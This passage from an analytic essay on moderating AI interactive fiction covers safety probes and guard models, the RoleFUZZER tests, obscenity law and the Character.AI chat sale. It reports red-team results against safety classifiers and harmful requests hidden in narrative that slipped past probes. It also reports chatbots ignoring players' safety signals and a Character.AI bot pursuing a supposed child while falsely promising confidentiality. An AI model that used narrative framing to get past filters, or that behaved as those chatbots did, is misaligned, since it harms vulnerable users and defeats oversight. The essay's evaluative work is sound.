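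| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for a verdict | 91% | 94% | 0.7% |

An attention probe averages the token scores with learned weights, so dilution affects it too. Averaging only ten tokens at a time raised recall on long prompts from 12% to 97%. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The last row of the table is also encouraging. Guard models lost most of their recall by 32,768 words in LongGuard, but Gemini 2.5 Flash found 94% of the harmful requests in far longer texts, so a capable model can avoid this loss. A service could ask its storytelling model directly, for example, whether everyone in the current scene is an adult, and reuse the computation already done on the earlier story.

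Other results from the same study are less promising for fiction. The ten-token probe caught 74% of conversations that became harmful gradually and 58% of harmful requests set within a narrative, which are the closest match to passage C. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 86% and 79%. The probe also wrongly flagged 11% of harmless conversations about security. The threshold may partly explain the misses, since Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. A service worried about a grave category could choose a lower threshold.

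### Judging a reply together with its prompt

A filter can also use context from the current exchange. If the engineer's apprentice asks whether a series of steps is correct and the engineer replies "Yes, exactly as you said", a filter cannot judge the reply without the question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then uses it as context to judge the reply as it is generated.

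The separate classifiers and the exchange classifier both guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hired testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's failure rate was about half as high, but two failures are too few to be confident of the difference. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four failures on average, with about a 20% chance of two or fewer. The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation.

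In interactive fiction, joint judgement helps most when the player supplies part of the prohibited content and the model confirms or completes it. It helps with passage B only if the prompt the classifier receives includes turn 12.

### Checking during generation

A probe scores every token, so the service can stop a continuation before the model finishes it. A separate filter can do this too. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks the storytelling model's output token by token and flags a reply only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or doubtful. Qwen3Guard-Stream is an independent guard model that uses its own activations, so it has access only to the text it receives.

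On average, the streaming version scored about two F1 points lower than the version that waits for the full reply. In a test on 813 hand-labeled replies, its first flag fell 86% of the time in the sentence where the problem began. If a service delayed its output by one sentence, the player would usually see none of the prohibited text. The service could then generate another continuation, as AI Dungeon does after a rejection.

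Streaming also avoids repeated work. An ordinary filter that rechecked a 300-token reply after every 32 tokens would make ten checks and process 1,740 tokens in total, while the streaming guard processes each token once. But streaming guards usually apply the OR rule from chunking to every token. As *NExT-Guard* (2026) describes, a reply counts as unsafe if the guard triggers at any point. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of one in a million per token would still interrupt about 9% of harmless stories the length of the 90,000-token siege.

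Training such a filter is difficult because a label usually applies to a whole reply. Two scenes may open with the same hundred words about an envoy entering the warlord's camp, but only one goes on to break the policy. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it breaks the policy.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens and giving the training error at token *t* the weight

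*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*z̄*ₖ/*τ*)

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and *τ* controls how strongly the weight favours the highest scores. The harmless opening gets a low score and therefore little weight, so the probe can treat it as harmless without much penalty. A high score anywhere in a harmless reply gets a large weight and a large penalty. The Qwen Team instead looks for the token where the harm starts. Several models continue the text from each point, and a token counts as the start only if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or doubtful and another model agrees that the text so far is already unsafe. The second condition matters for fiction, where a tense opening often leads to violence but isn't a violation itself.

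### A cheap test first, a slower reader second

A service that combines a quick first test with a slower model that sees more of the story can set two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂. It allows the turn if the first test's score is at or below *t*₁, blocks it if the score is at or above *t*₂, and otherwise sends it to the slower model.

A probe adds little computation because it reuses what the storytelling model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Their final system uses a probe to check all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

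| System | Computation (separate classifiers = 100) | Refused production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In the system with a small and a larger classifier, a large part of the savings comes from newer models and faster software rather than from the two stages. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts against the final system, the lowest rate of the four, though again from a very small count. If the refusal rate of 0.05% applied to each turn of the siege, about 14% of such stories would have at least one refusal. But most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the rate in a war story could be much higher.

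The average cost of checking a turn is

*C* = *c* + *e* × *L* × *p*

where *c* is the cost of the cheap test, *e* is the share of turns sent on, *L* is the average length of the story at that point, and *p* is the price per token. For the siege, *L* is about 45,000 tokens. The table assumes that the probe costs nothing extra, the slower model rereads the entire story so far at Llama Guard 4's price of $0.18 per million tokens, and the escalated turns are spread evenly.

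| Share of turns sent on | Turns reread in full | Tokens | Cost per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 16.5 | 0.74 million | $0.13 |
| 10% | 30 | 1.35 million | $0.24 |
| 50% | 150 | 6.8 million | $1.22 |
| 100% | 300 | 13.5 million | $2.44 |

A service without access to activations could use an ordinary filter with a four-turn window as the cheap test, which would add 6.5 cents per story. For 100,000 stories a month, escalating 5.5% of turns would cost about $13,000, compared with $244,000 for escalating every turn. But a violence probe might flag half the turns of a siege as doubtful, which would shrink the saving to 50%. The cost also depends on when the doubtful turns occur. If the same 16.5 turns fell in the last third of the story, rereading would cost 22 cents per story instead of 13.

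*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests another trigger for the slower check. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness may depend on context or policy. The Qwen Team trained stricter and more lenient versions of the filter and applied this label to examples that those versions classified differently. The warlord's threat in passage A might well get this label, and the slower model could then clear it. Passage B probably wouldn't, because it reads like an ordinary romance and both strict and lenient filters would label it safe.

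The slower model never receives what the first test misses, so the first test needs a low threshold for escalation. This is acceptable because a mistaken escalation briefly delays the player but doesn't block the scene.

In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a high enough probe score can block a scene even when the slower classifier's score favors clearing it. For escalated text, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. With a threshold of 0, a classifier score of −4 would clear text that the probe scored at 2 (total −0.7) but not text that the probe scored at 4 (total 0.4).

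### Do models follow the rules of a role?

A service can also tell the storytelling model what kind of story to write. The instructions might permit menace and battlefield deaths, forbid gore and any romance involving minors, and require the model to pause if the player shows real distress. Since the model produces the story, it would prevent violations by following these rules, instead of leaving them to be caught afterwards.

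In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on a fantasy villain, an undead king called Lord Malachar. Four rules required the villain to stay menacing, never leave character, respect the player's safety signals, and suggest violence rather than describe it graphically. The signals included the safeword "lantern", a request to stop, and a statement that the player was under 18. A language model played users whose goals made these rules harder to follow.

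The models failed in opposite ways. Qwen3-32B ignored safety signals in 58% of conversations and Gemma 4 31B did so in 62%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's main failure was leaving character, which it did in 73%. For a grieving player in passage D, a model that keeps playing the villain is much worse than one that leaves character. Leaving character can be the right response to real distress, but Haiku's lapses were concentrated in conversations where players stepped outside the story or tried to control it, which often happens in harmless play.

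These percentages overstate how often the rules would fail in ordinary games, because the test searched for weak points, and by its last round 60% of the conversations were variations on scenarios that had already exposed them. The judge agreed with human raters only 76% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, though it agreed with them on 91% of clear breaches. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so they can't show whether a model would still respect "lantern" at turn 210.

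### Why do models play villains badly?

A model can also play a role badly by making a permitted villain too mild or too crude. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between flawed characters and egoists, so models seem to have more trouble with selfishness than with outright malice.

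Models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, two rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. This could make moderation harder, because a violence filter is more likely to flag a warlord who screams threats than one who flatters an envoy he plans to betray. Nobody appears to have measured this effect.

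Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. They point out that Claude models ranked high for general chat but much lower for playing villains, and that negative traits drew the largest deductions. This evidence is weak. They didn't measure how much safety training each model had received, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked lowest on villains, below the Claude models. The average deduction was only slightly larger for negative traits (3.41) than for positive ones (3.16). Villains described as loyal lost more points (3.74) than those described as manipulative (3.39), although loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training.

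*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test, comparing versions of the same OLMo model from before and after preference training, in which a model learns to favour the answers people prefer. The average gap in scores between scenes with mostly moral characters and scenes with mostly immoral ones grew from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The score for fidelity to the character fell from 13.4 to 7.0 in immoral scenes and rose slightly in moral ones.

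This is good evidence that preference training made the problem worse in that model. It doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because preference training also rewards helpful or pleasant answers. More than half of the final gap existed before this stage. Jun and colleagues suggest that immoral characters may also be harder to play because their profiles contain more conflict and manipulation.

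Telling Qwen3-8B to stay in character raised its score on immoral scenes only slightly, from 18.9 to 19.7, and lowered its score on moral scenes from 24.9 to 23.3. A second method compared the model's next-word predictions with and without the immoral parts of the character's profile, and amplified the difference. This raised fidelity in immoral scenes from 6.4 to 14.4, while the share of immoral characters' lines that Llama Guard 4 flagged rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Portraying villains more faithfully therefore doesn't seem to require much more prohibited text, although Llama Guard 4 misses a lot and the test covered single lines rather than what built up over a conversation.

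### Could the model and its probe share a blind spot?

The main objection to relying on the storytelling model is that it may be wrong about the story. If the model mistakenly writes Wren as an adult, its activations may represent an adult too, and the probe would detect no problem. The same could happen in passage C if a long, convincing fantasy led the model to represent a working technique as a harmless fictional detail.

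A probe can still detect harm in a reply that the model was willing to write. Cunningham and colleagues tested one on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about weapons. In about 1.4% of them, the model gave a harmful answer and the probe failed to flag it. We can't calculate the probe's recall from this figure because we don't know how many answers were harmful. The exchanges were also cut to 20,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the length of the siege story, and a weapons recipe is easier to recognise from its own words than a character's age.

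The best reply to the objection is to keep an independent filter alongside the probe. In the same experiment, the scores of two separate classifiers correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. The researchers chose the combination weights on the test data, which makes the result look a little better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

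The second check adds more when the two make different mistakes. If a probe misses 10% of prohibited passages and a filter misses 20%, together they miss 2% when their errors are independent, but 10% when the filter also misses everything that the probe misses.

The filter therefore needs its own source of facts as well as its own weights. If the storytelling model writes the filter's summary, one mistake about Wren's age will affect both. A separately extracted story record could reveal that mistake, and a difference between the record and the storytelling model's answer would be a good reason to reread turn 12.

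## Should a story be judged by the passage or as a whole, and who may read it?

Even if the service rereads turn 12 and settles every fact about Wren, it still needs a rule for weighing one passage against the rest of the story, and another for who may read the story to decide. Courts faced the first problem long before language models existed, mostly in cases about obscene books.

### From the worst page to the whole book

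The older approach takes its name from *Regina v. Hicklin*, an English case about a pamphlet attacking the Catholic confessional. According to *Unmasking The Confessional Unmasked*, Lord Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn set out his test of obscenity on 29 April 1868. Under that test, a text was obscene if it tended to deprave and corrupt people who were open to such influences and might come across it.

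American judges turned this into a rule about passages. In *United States v. Bennett* (1879), they held that a court could condemn a book on its offending paragraphs alone. In *United States v. One Book Entitled Ulysses by James Joyce* (1934), the Second Circuit traced this rule to a passing remark by Cockburn and pointed out that half of the work in *Hicklin* had been obscene. The *Bennett* rule works like chunking with an OR rule, where one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole work, and it is just as harsh on long works.

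Customs officers seized James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and its American publisher, Random House, went to court. In *United States v. One Book Called Ulysses*, the trial judge, Woolsey (1933), says he read the whole novel once and the passages the government complained about several times, giving the case his spare time for many weeks. He then asked two friends with good literary judgement, separately and without revealing his own view, whether the book was obscene. Both thought it was not. Woolsey also considered the book's effect on a person with average sexual instincts, whereas the earlier test had considered the person most easily corrupted.

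The government lost its appeal by two votes to one. Judge Augustus Hand conceded that many long passages were obscene under any fair definition, but he found that they helped to portray the characters' thoughts and that the erotic passages were "submerged in the book as a whole". A filter could reach that last result by accident, because the erotic passages are a small share of the text, but deciding whether a passage serves the story requires understanding both. Judge Manton, who dissented, relied on a list of 33 pages from a novel of more than 760, or about 4%.

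In *Roth v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the *Hicklin* test nationwide because it could treat legitimate writing about sex as obscene. Under the new test, jurors considered the dominant theme of the whole work and its effect on the average person, by the community standards of the time. The Court approved a trial judge's instruction that jurors were "not to consider detached or separate portions". It also upheld Roth's conviction for mailing an obscene book and obscene circulars, so judging the whole work doesn't always help the defendant.

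The current American test comes from Chief Justice Burger (1973), in *Miller v. California*. A work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. Taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, by community standards.
2. It shows, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

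The second condition omits the words "taken as a whole", so a single scene can satisfy it. The other two also depend on the rest of the work, which must be more than a token addition. In *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not redeem an otherwise obscene book. Two sentences about a siege, typed before a request for explicit text, are a similarly token addition.

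These decisions limit what American governments can punish, but a private company can set stricter rules. They also concern sex, and their reasoning does not apply to the usable technique in passage C.

### When the rest of the work doesn't count

The Supreme Court put child pornography outside the protection of the First Amendment in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). A court need not consider such a work as a whole, mainly because a real child was abused to make the images and the surrounding story does not undo that abuse. For the same reason, the Court limited this category to visual material and left written descriptions under the ordinary obscenity test.

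Passage B consists only of words about an invented squire, so an American jury would have to consider the whole siege story before finding the scene obscene, although it might still do so. Companies that ban every sexual depiction of a minor have a stricter rule, which applies regardless of the story's literary merit.

English law kept Cockburn's idea of harm but stopped judging works by isolated passages. Under the Obscene Publications Act 1959, the test applies to the effect of an article taken as a whole, or of any one item if the article contains several distinct items. Ormerod and Laird (2021) write that the statutory test otherwise largely reproduces *Hicklin*, including its concern with corrupting the likely readers. The test is still demanding. Ormerod and Laird describe an appeal in which the court quashed a conviction because the trial judge had let the jury think "obscene" meant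 merely repulsive or lewd.

Canada's criminal law on child pornography goes further and covers some purely written material, but in *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) its Supreme Court made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. A storytelling model writes half of the siege, and a company stores all of it, so it is unclear whether the exception would protect the player in passage B.

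The law in all three countries is also unsettled on other points. An English court would have to decide whether 300 turns are one article or 300 distinct items. In the United States, Burger allowed juries to apply their own community's standards instead of national ones. Indian courts have also replaced *Hicklin* with community standards, according to *Hicklin test*. It is hard to say which community's standards apply when the player, the company and the computer running the model are in three different places and the story has one reader.

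### Which facts do companies' own rules require?

OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors outright but is more lenient about hazardous information that the user supplied. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also treats child sexual abuse material as an absolute limit, but it lets the model judge realistic crime in fiction by its creative value and possible misuse. AI Dungeon's built-in filter covers less than either company's rules, and the rating the player chooses sets most other limits.

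| Rule | Story facts a filter would need |
|---|---|
| No sexual content involving minors (OpenAI, Anthropic) | The age of everyone in the scene, at that point in the story |
| Nothing that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children (AI Dungeon) | The ages, and for "promotes" and "glorifies", the story's attitude to the abuse |
| Hazardous information only when transforming the user's text (OpenAI) | Whether each technical detail came from the player or the model |
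| Realistic crime weighed against misuse (Anthropic) | What the scene does for the plot, and how the player has steered it |
| Limits by rating (AI Dungeon) | Usually none beyond the passage, apart from the player's setting |

The absolute rule is the simplest to write, but the filter can apply it only if it is given the ages. A story record could supply them, and could also show whether the player or the model introduced a technical detail. If the player pasted in the engineer's technique at turn 40 and the engineer repeats it at turn 210, the model will look like the source to a filter that sees only four turns.

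A story's attitude toward what it depicts is much harder to put in a record. A novel about a survivor may describe abuse in order to condemn it, and the condemnation may come chapters later or be left to the reader. A record entry such as "narrator disapproves" is already an interpretation of the whole story, so the filter would depend on the judgement of whatever model wrote it.

### A story without an ending

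Woolsey had many weeks to judge a finished novel. At turn 210, the filter has seconds to judge a scene, and the last 90 turns of the siege haven't been written. Suppose the warlord tortures a prisoner, and the player plans to spend those 90 turns on the consequences. The filter can't detect that plan. If it blocks the scene, the player may never write the ending that would have justified the torture scene.

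In 1921, a year before Joyce published the complete *Ulysses*, a New York court convicted two magazine editors for printing one episode of it. A filter that checked the novel as Joyce wrote it would have had to allow or block page 173, the first page on Manton's list, with more than three-quarters of the book still to come.

Waiting for the ending isn't a solution, because a player can promise one and never write it, and many interactive stories stop when the player loses interest. It can also be hard to tell what counts as the whole work. The WildChat user who reworked one story in more than 30 conversations may have written one work or more than 30. If a player rejects a continuation and asks for another, the rejected version may or may not belong to the story.

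Private stories also lack some of the evidence that judges used. Hand found the opinion of respected critics persuasive for a modern book, and the judgment of past readers persuasive for an old one, but nobody has reviewed the siege story. Woolsey first considered Joyce's intent, but the player writes with a model and may not know where the plot is going.

A service could apply the whole-work standard to the story so far and treat the result as provisional. It could let the torture scene through if the first 209 turns make it a plausible part of a war story, and judge it again if the player publishes the finished adventure. A mistake does less damage while the player is the only reader. Waiting for the rest of the story doesn't help with passage C, because no ending would make the technique less usable. It also doesn't help with passage B once the filter has Wren's age, if the policy prohibits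 the depiction itself.

### What happened to Character.AI's stored chats

Judging a story as a whole requires storing it. Character.AI's users role-play with the same characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in October 2026, those chats became part of the assets it could sell.

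*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" in a court filing and asked for an independent privacy adviser. The policy allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was already trying to sell its assets. But when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that a character posing as a therapist had promised testers that what they shared would stay "just between you and me".

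The court ordered that a consumer privacy ombudsman be appointed to review any proposed sale. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), written for Oregon's justice department, reports that the trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist.

In mid-November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Hong (2026) examined the proposed contract in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The contract offered $10 million in cash and neither required the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections nor restricted what the buyer could do with the data afterwards. The sale would include the chats, IP addresses, location-related metadata and the internal risk scores of users the company had flagged.

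A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The coalition complained that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors.

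Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai says the sale is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says chat histories will move with the platform so that users can continue their stories, but no accounts or data of users under 18 will be transferred. The court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

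Leaving out the minors' accounts meets one of the coalition's main demands, but perhaps only in part. The states had also objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors. The company's statement doesn't mention old chats by users who have since turned 18, and children who registered as adults would presumably count as adults.

Character.AI kept the chats mainly because its product depends on long conversations, and it would have had them without any filter. But the risk scores exist only because the company was assessing its users. A story record built for moderation would add more data of this kind. It would list which characters had sex, how old they were and which entries are in dispute. Such a list is much quicker to search than 60,000 words of fantasy, and much easier to misread without the story itself.

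### The case for leaving private fiction alone

*Ulysses*, *Roth* and *Miller* concerned material that someone had imported or mailed. A private story, by contrast, never reaches the public, and its only reader helped write it. For some AI Dungeon players, the possibility of staff reading their stories did more damage than any blocked scene.

Removing names from a story may not protect the player who wrote it. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that months of detailed chats can identify a person even without a name. An outside filter company learns little about the player from one unlabelled 800-word passage, but if it gets the entire story at every turn, it also gets details such as recurring fears, place names and a plot that resembles the player's own divorce.

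An invented scene is also poor evidence about its author. A crime novelist would collect many risk points. If those points stay attached to an account when a new owner acquires it, the novelist may have no chance to explain them.

### The case for scanning it

A chatbot company's model writes half of the text, which makes the company different from a notebook maker. When Character.AI's character Kai pursued a supposed 12-year-old, the harmful messages came from the company's product. If the company had been barred from examining private chats, it could not have detected those messages unless the child complained. According to Smalley, at least seven families have sued the company over suicides or mental health harms that they attribute to its chatbots.

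State attorneys general made the same argument in August 2025, when Raoul, Jackson and colleagues (2025) warned AI companies that they would have to answer for knowingly harming children. Their letter, quoted in PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*, called the companies "the most immediate line of defense" because they have immediate access to data about users' interactions. Illinois and North Carolina, whose attorneys general signed the letter, are among the states that now oppose the sale of the chats, according to Giella's list.

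Those positions are compatible in principle, since a company can use a conversation to protect someone without gaining the right to sell it. In practice they still conflict, because deleting text keeps a company from selling or leaking it but also from searching it for a character's age or a player's earlier mention of suicide.

The argument for scanning is strongest for passages C and D, which could harm a real person, and weakest for passage A, which threatens only an imaginary envoy. People disagree most about passage B. Some consider the depiction wrong whoever reads it, while others see no victim if the text never leaves its author's account. They would still disagree even if the filter used a longer window and could detect Wren's age.

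### Checks that expose less of the story

The mildest form of scanning is an automatic check with no human reading the story, though the player still has to trust software with it. AI Dungeon promises something close to this for private stories. This works well when a flag only makes the game write another continuation. But if a flag can lead to a ban or a report to the police, leaving out human readers removes the people most likely to notice a mistake.

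A service can also keep facts longer than text. For passage B, it could delete the filter's copy of turn 12 within minutes, as long as it kept an entry for Wren's age for the next 198 turns. With its source sentence, that entry might take 50 tokens, compared with 90,000 for the whole story. Some errors would be harder to correct, because a reviewer could no longer read the rest of the roll call to check that "the squire" was Wren. The service would also have trouble recognising an explanation that the engineer gave in pieces over many scenes.

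Deleting the filter's copy of a passage quickly achieves little if the service keeps the story so the player can return to it. The company could encrypt saved stories with a key that stays on the player's device and unlock them only during play. It would then have far less readable text to sell in a bankruptcy. It could also delete the moderation record along with the story, and keep both separate from the player's identity.

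Users could also have a say in any sale. Saubestre argues that a privacy policy accepted long before a sale shouldn't be the only protection, and that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer gets their data. Under that rule, Character.AI's adult users could have kept their stories by agreeing to the transfer, and the buyer would not have received the chats of people who had forgotten their accounts.

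Appeals can respect privacy too, if the player chooses what the reviewer sees. After a mistaken flag on passage A, the player could send the threat with two earlier scenes that establish the warlord as the villain. Reviewers would also have much less to read. At a false alarm rate of 2%, 100,000 siege stories a month would produce about 600,000 mistaken flags. If players appealed one in a hundred of these flags and each appeal took five minutes to review, the service would need about three full-time reviewers. It would need about 150 if they read all 60,000 words of the story for each appeal.

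When players choose which context to show, they have reason to include what excuses a passage and leave out what condemns it, so appeals can correct false alarms but will never reveal a missed violation. In an appeal over passage B, the player could send ten tender scenes and omit turn 12. The reviewer would therefore need to see the recorded age and the sentence it came from alongside whatever the player sends. The player should see them too, in case the program mistook one character for another.
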